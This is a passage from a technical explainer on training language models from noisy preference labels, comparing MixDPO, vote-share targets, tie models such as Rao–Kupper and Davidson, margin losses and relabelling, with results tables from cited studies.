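MixDPO did better in every row, but the close pairs don't account for all of the gain. On Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO reached a raw win rate of 30.43% while discarding half of the data. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored lower than plain DPO with Llama-3-8B (16.6% against 20.4%) and about the same with Mistral.

An ablation on Llama-3-8B compared three ways of handling the hard pairs. All three models first had the same DPO training on the easier pairs. One then continued with DPO on the hard pairs, one stopped, and one switched to fine-tuning on their chosen responses. Compared with stopping, fine-tuning notably raised the length-controlled win rate with little loss in the raw win rate. The gain appears only after correcting for length, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly made the answers shorter. Pang and colleagues also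 credit it with countering DPO's tendency towards long answers.

The ablation shows that the chosen responses were useful, but not that the comparisons were. Fine-tuning never uses the rejected response, so the model learns nothing about which of the two is better or why. For the email about Tuesday's meeting, either subject line would probably work equally well for fine-tuning. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning on the rejected responses from the same pairs. If the results were as good, the labels would have contributed nothing.

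The chosen responses in UltraFeedback aren't especially good training material in general. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all of them, without DPO, its length-controlled win rate fell from 3.73% to 0.27%. A small amount of this fine-tuning after DPO may help because it corrects side effects of DPO, such as long answers.

The size of that dose matters a great deal:

| Rating-gap threshold | Pairs used for fine-tuning | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
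|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| 1 | 18,653 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

Only the lowest threshold beat plain DPO on the length-controlled measure. At a threshold of 1.5, the model scored about the same as it had before training. Because fine-tuning comes last, a long run of it may undo what the model learned from DPO. Mixing the two kinds of training throughout would show whether the order is the problem.

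In another test, Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of pairs with the next-hardest tenth, so the hardest pairs went to DPO and slightly easier ones to fine-tuning. The length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42% to 8.72%. They present this as evidence that the method tolerates rating errors, since the result is still close to the baselines. But the swap removed all of the length-controlled advantage over plain DPO, although the method's raw win rate stayed well ahead (30.31% against 16.77%). The length-controlled gain therefore seems to depend heavily on sending the right pairs to fine-tuning.

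MixDPO requires almost no extra work, because the ratings already exist. For Selective DPO, computing the held-out losses took about 20 minutes on eight graphics processors, which could train on the full dataset in 40 minutes. MixDPO suits near-ties between two good responses and also hard pairs, since a model can learn from a correct explanation of why 2047 isn't prime without having to score it above the fluent wrong answer. However, the model still learns something false from a mislabelled pair and only one side's answer from a contested pair.

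### Training on vote shares

If several raters have judged a pair, a developer can use the share of votes as the label. A 2–1 vote becomes a target of 0.67. For a margin $m$ and a target $t$, the loss is

$$L = -t\log\sigma(m) - (1-t)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and each pair pushes its margin with a strength of $t - \sigma(m)$. With a target of 0.67, the push falls to zero at a margin of 0.69, where the model gives the majority's response a 67% chance of winning. Beyond that point, the push reverses and pulls the margin back. A majority label keeps pushing the margin upward however large it becomes, and a deleted pair doesn't push at all.

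| Current margin | Majority label | Vote share | Geometric version | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.69 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0 |

Training on the three votes separately, each weighted by a third, would give the same gradient as training on the vote share. Zhang and colleagues trained on separate votes in *Diverging Preferences* and obtained less decisive reward models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also trains a reward model on the share of raters who prefer each response, and adds rough quality labels for individual responses.

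The geometric version in the table comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which reports that DPO with ordinary vote-share targets works poorly when most labels are only modestly confident. It instead multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss by $2t-1$. This factor is 0.9 for a target of 0.95, 0.33 for a 2–1 vote, and zero for an even split, so close pairs count for less and ties don't count at all. But the loss never pushes a margin back down, so margins can keep growing as they do with majority labels.

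The team tested both versions on summaries, Anthropic's dialogues and a planning dataset, using a language model's confidence in place of human vote shares. The geometric version consistently beat the baselines, with the largest gains where modestly confident labels were most common. These results concern how to use a judge model's uncertainty, so they don't show how well either method handles real differences among people.

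A simulation in the same work offers an explanation. It has 100 possible actions, and many of the training examples come from a low-reward region. The ordinary vote-share loss fitted the data accurately, but the resulting model still gave its highest probability to a low-reward action. DPO with binary labels and the geometric version moved more probability to high-reward actions. With the vote-share loss, the pull towards the reference distribution was too strong for accurate margins to overcome, so a lower $\beta$ would probably have helped. Developers who replace majority labels with vote shares should therefore tune $\beta$ again, because the learned margins will be smaller.

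Training on vote shares suits contested pairs and near-ties, because an even split holds the margin at zero and a 60/40 split keeps it small. Vote shares don't distinguish the two kinds of pair, which reward models that predict a distribution of scores are designed to do. They also limit the damage from a single misclick, though a clear factual pair with one careless vote out of three gets a target that is too cautious. If most raters prefer the fluent but wrong answer to the prime-number question, the target favors that answer. The method adds no labeling cost when a dataset already includes individual votes. Otherwise, collecting three votes per pair costs three times as much as collecting one.

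### Ties as a third outcome

Raters can also say that neither response is better. The Bradley–Terry model has no place for this answer, but statisticians extended it long ago. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that people can't perceive differences below some threshold $\alpha$. With $\nu = e^\alpha$, their model gives

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

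Roger Davidson proposed a different model in 1970, in which ties leave the odds between winning and losing unchanged:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{win})$$

The constant $\nu$ controls how common ties are. The table uses $\nu=3$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Margin | Bradley–Terry: win / loss | Rao–Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
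|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 2 | 88% / 12% | 71% / 25% / 4% | 53% / 39% / 7% |
| 4 | 98% / 2% | 95% / 5% / 1% | 78% / 21% / 1% |

Deleting the ties has different effects under the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models. If the true margin is 2, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the remaining votes learns a margin of 2 under Davidson's model, so deletion causes no bias. Under Rao–Kupper, it learns 2.8, because people who notice only large differences rarely pick the worse response.

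Forcing raters to choose shrinks the learned margin instead. If they break ties at random, it is 1.0 under Davidson and 1.6 under Rao–Kupper. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves that this shrinkage always occurs under Rao–Kupper. The shrinkage can't exceed $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 when $\nu=3$.

In DPO, either model can replace the Bradley–Terry formula, with the implicit margin as $m$. Training then raises the margin for pairs labeled as wins and moves it towards zero for pairs labeled as ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both versions on translation and summarization in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In the main translation experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations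 formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind.

Adding the tied pairs to plain DPO made translations and summaries worse, which supports the usual practice of discarding them. Training with either tie model matched the performance of DPO on clear pairs alone and kept the language model closer to the reference model. At the same distance from the reference model, the tie models performed better than DPO trained only on clear pairs.

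Discarding the ties also had a drawback that was not visible in task performance. The team measured implicit margins on new translation pairs after training with $\beta=0.1$.

| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Average margin, tied pairs | Standard deviation, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clear pairs only | 8.2 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| DPO on clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper on both | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
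| Davidson on both | 4.6 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

After training on clear pairs alone, the model had a near-certain preference for one translation or the other in most tied pairs. The filter had removed the only examples that could teach it to recognize equally good translations. The tie models learned to do this and still separated the clear pairs.

Experiments with chat data show smaller benefits. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B with a version of the Rao–Kupper model and measured how often it ranked non-tied test pairs correctly. In UltraFeedback, they counted a pair as tied if both responses had the same rating. Chatarena contains human judgments.

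| Training data | DPO | Rao–Kupper version |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40% | 77.20% |
| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00% | 76.40% |
| Chatarena, no ties | 77.47% | 76.80% |
| Chatarena, 17% ties | 76.33% | 78.47% |

Ties helped the Rao–Kupper version on Chatarena and slightly hurt it on UltraFeedback. Each UltraFeedback figure has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so chance could explain much of this difference. The source of the ties could also matter, because people often prefer one of two equally rated responses, as in HelpSteer2, while a person who declares a tie has compared the two directly. The UltraFeedback training sets also had a fixed size of 20,000, so each tie replaced a clear pair. A developer who would otherwise delete the ties loses no clear pairs by keeping them.

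Liu and colleagues used two language models to look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs in HH-RLHF. One model found only 847 and the other 3,553. The tie model's advantage over plain DPO grew as the share of these ties in the training set increased. The advantage was clearest when every pair was a tie, but plain DPO was a weak baseline in that case because it had only arbitrary preferences to learn from.

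Tie models suit near-ties. They take little extra work if raters have a tie button, although some raters may use it to avoid difficult decisions. They suit contested pairs poorly if the developer records a 2–2 split as a tie, because raters who disagree aren't indifferent, as with the people advising the novelist's friend. They don't correct mislabelled pairs, and they help with hard pairs only if raters don't choose a tie when they can't work out the answer.

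### Larger margins for clearer pairs

If raters say how strongly they prefer a response, the loss can require a larger score difference $\delta$ on clearer pairs:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)-\delta\big)$$

Meta used this margin loss for Llama 2's reward models, with a larger $\delta$ for "significantly better" than for weaker preferences, but dropped it for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with more data. A close pair gets a $\delta$ near zero, so the model still trains on it without being forced to score the two responses far apart. In Guo and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, ODPO, a version of DPO based on the same idea, ranked 76.78% of test pairs correctly and plain DPO ranked 76.40%, a difference well within sampling error. Matching the loss to the data may matter more when pairs vary widely. Fan and colleagues cite earlier results in which low-gap data gave a win rate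 of 43% at $\beta=0.1$ and 33% at $\beta=0.5$, while high-gap data gave 7% and 31%. Margin losses suit near-ties in datasets with reliable strength ratings, which take raters only a little extra time. If a rater wrongly labels a response "significantly better", the large $\delta$ increases the wrong label's effect on training. Margin losses also exaggerate preferences on contested pairs if each side feels strongly.

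### Paying for more judgments

All of these losses use the existing labels, so none can be used to establish that February 2028 has 29 days. Someone has to recheck the pair to do that, and concentrating the checks on disputed pairs makes them affordable.

In the earlier example, a filter flags 20,000 of 100,000 pairs, and 60% of the flagged pairs are mislabelled. Collecting two more votes on each flagged pair requires 40,000 votes, compared with 200,000 for the whole dataset. The developer keeps a label if both new raters support it, reverses it if both oppose it, and deletes the pair if they split. If every flagged pair has a right answer and each new rater finds it 80% of the time, about 13,600 of the flagged pairs survive, and only 6% of their labels are wrong. Deleting all the flagged pairs would discard 8,000 correct labels and the chance to fix the other 12,000.

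Relabeling works less well for near-ties, where the new votes are almost as arbitrary as the old ones. On contested pairs, it can introduce bias. Suppose 70% of raters prefer concise answers, and a filter model flags every label that favors a detailed one. If the developer reverses a flagged label only when two new raters both oppose it, the labels shift from 70/30 to about 85/15. This happens even if no rater makes a mistake, because only the minority's votes are checked again. Sending a random sample of unflagged pairs to the same raters would reveal the problem, because they would oppose many of those labels too.

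Hard pairs may need expert review instead of more votes, because a larger panel that is misled by the same fluent but incorrect answer will only make the wrong label look more certain. Expert review costs much more per pair, so it makes most sense where answers can be checked and errors are serious, as in medicine or programming.

Skywork-Reward-V2 combines human checks with automatic relabelling. People verified a smaller set of preferences with help from language models, and the team used their judgments to guide automatic curation of a much larger set. Training used 26 million of the roughly 40 million pairs. In the human checks on reversed labels, the project's filter did much better than an older reward model. However, the filter also combined two reward models, so the human judgments may not explain the whole improvement.

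Automatic relabelling takes little effort per pair, but it needs a more accurate filter than deletion does, because wrongly reversing a label makes a good label bad, while wrongly deleting the pair only loses it. In Yeh and Li's comparison, where models made the decisions without human checks, removing disputed pairs usually worked better than reversing them. Relabelling therefore suits mislabelled pairs when people have checked a sample and confirmed that the filter is nearly always right. On hard pairs, it can replace correct labels with wrong ones.
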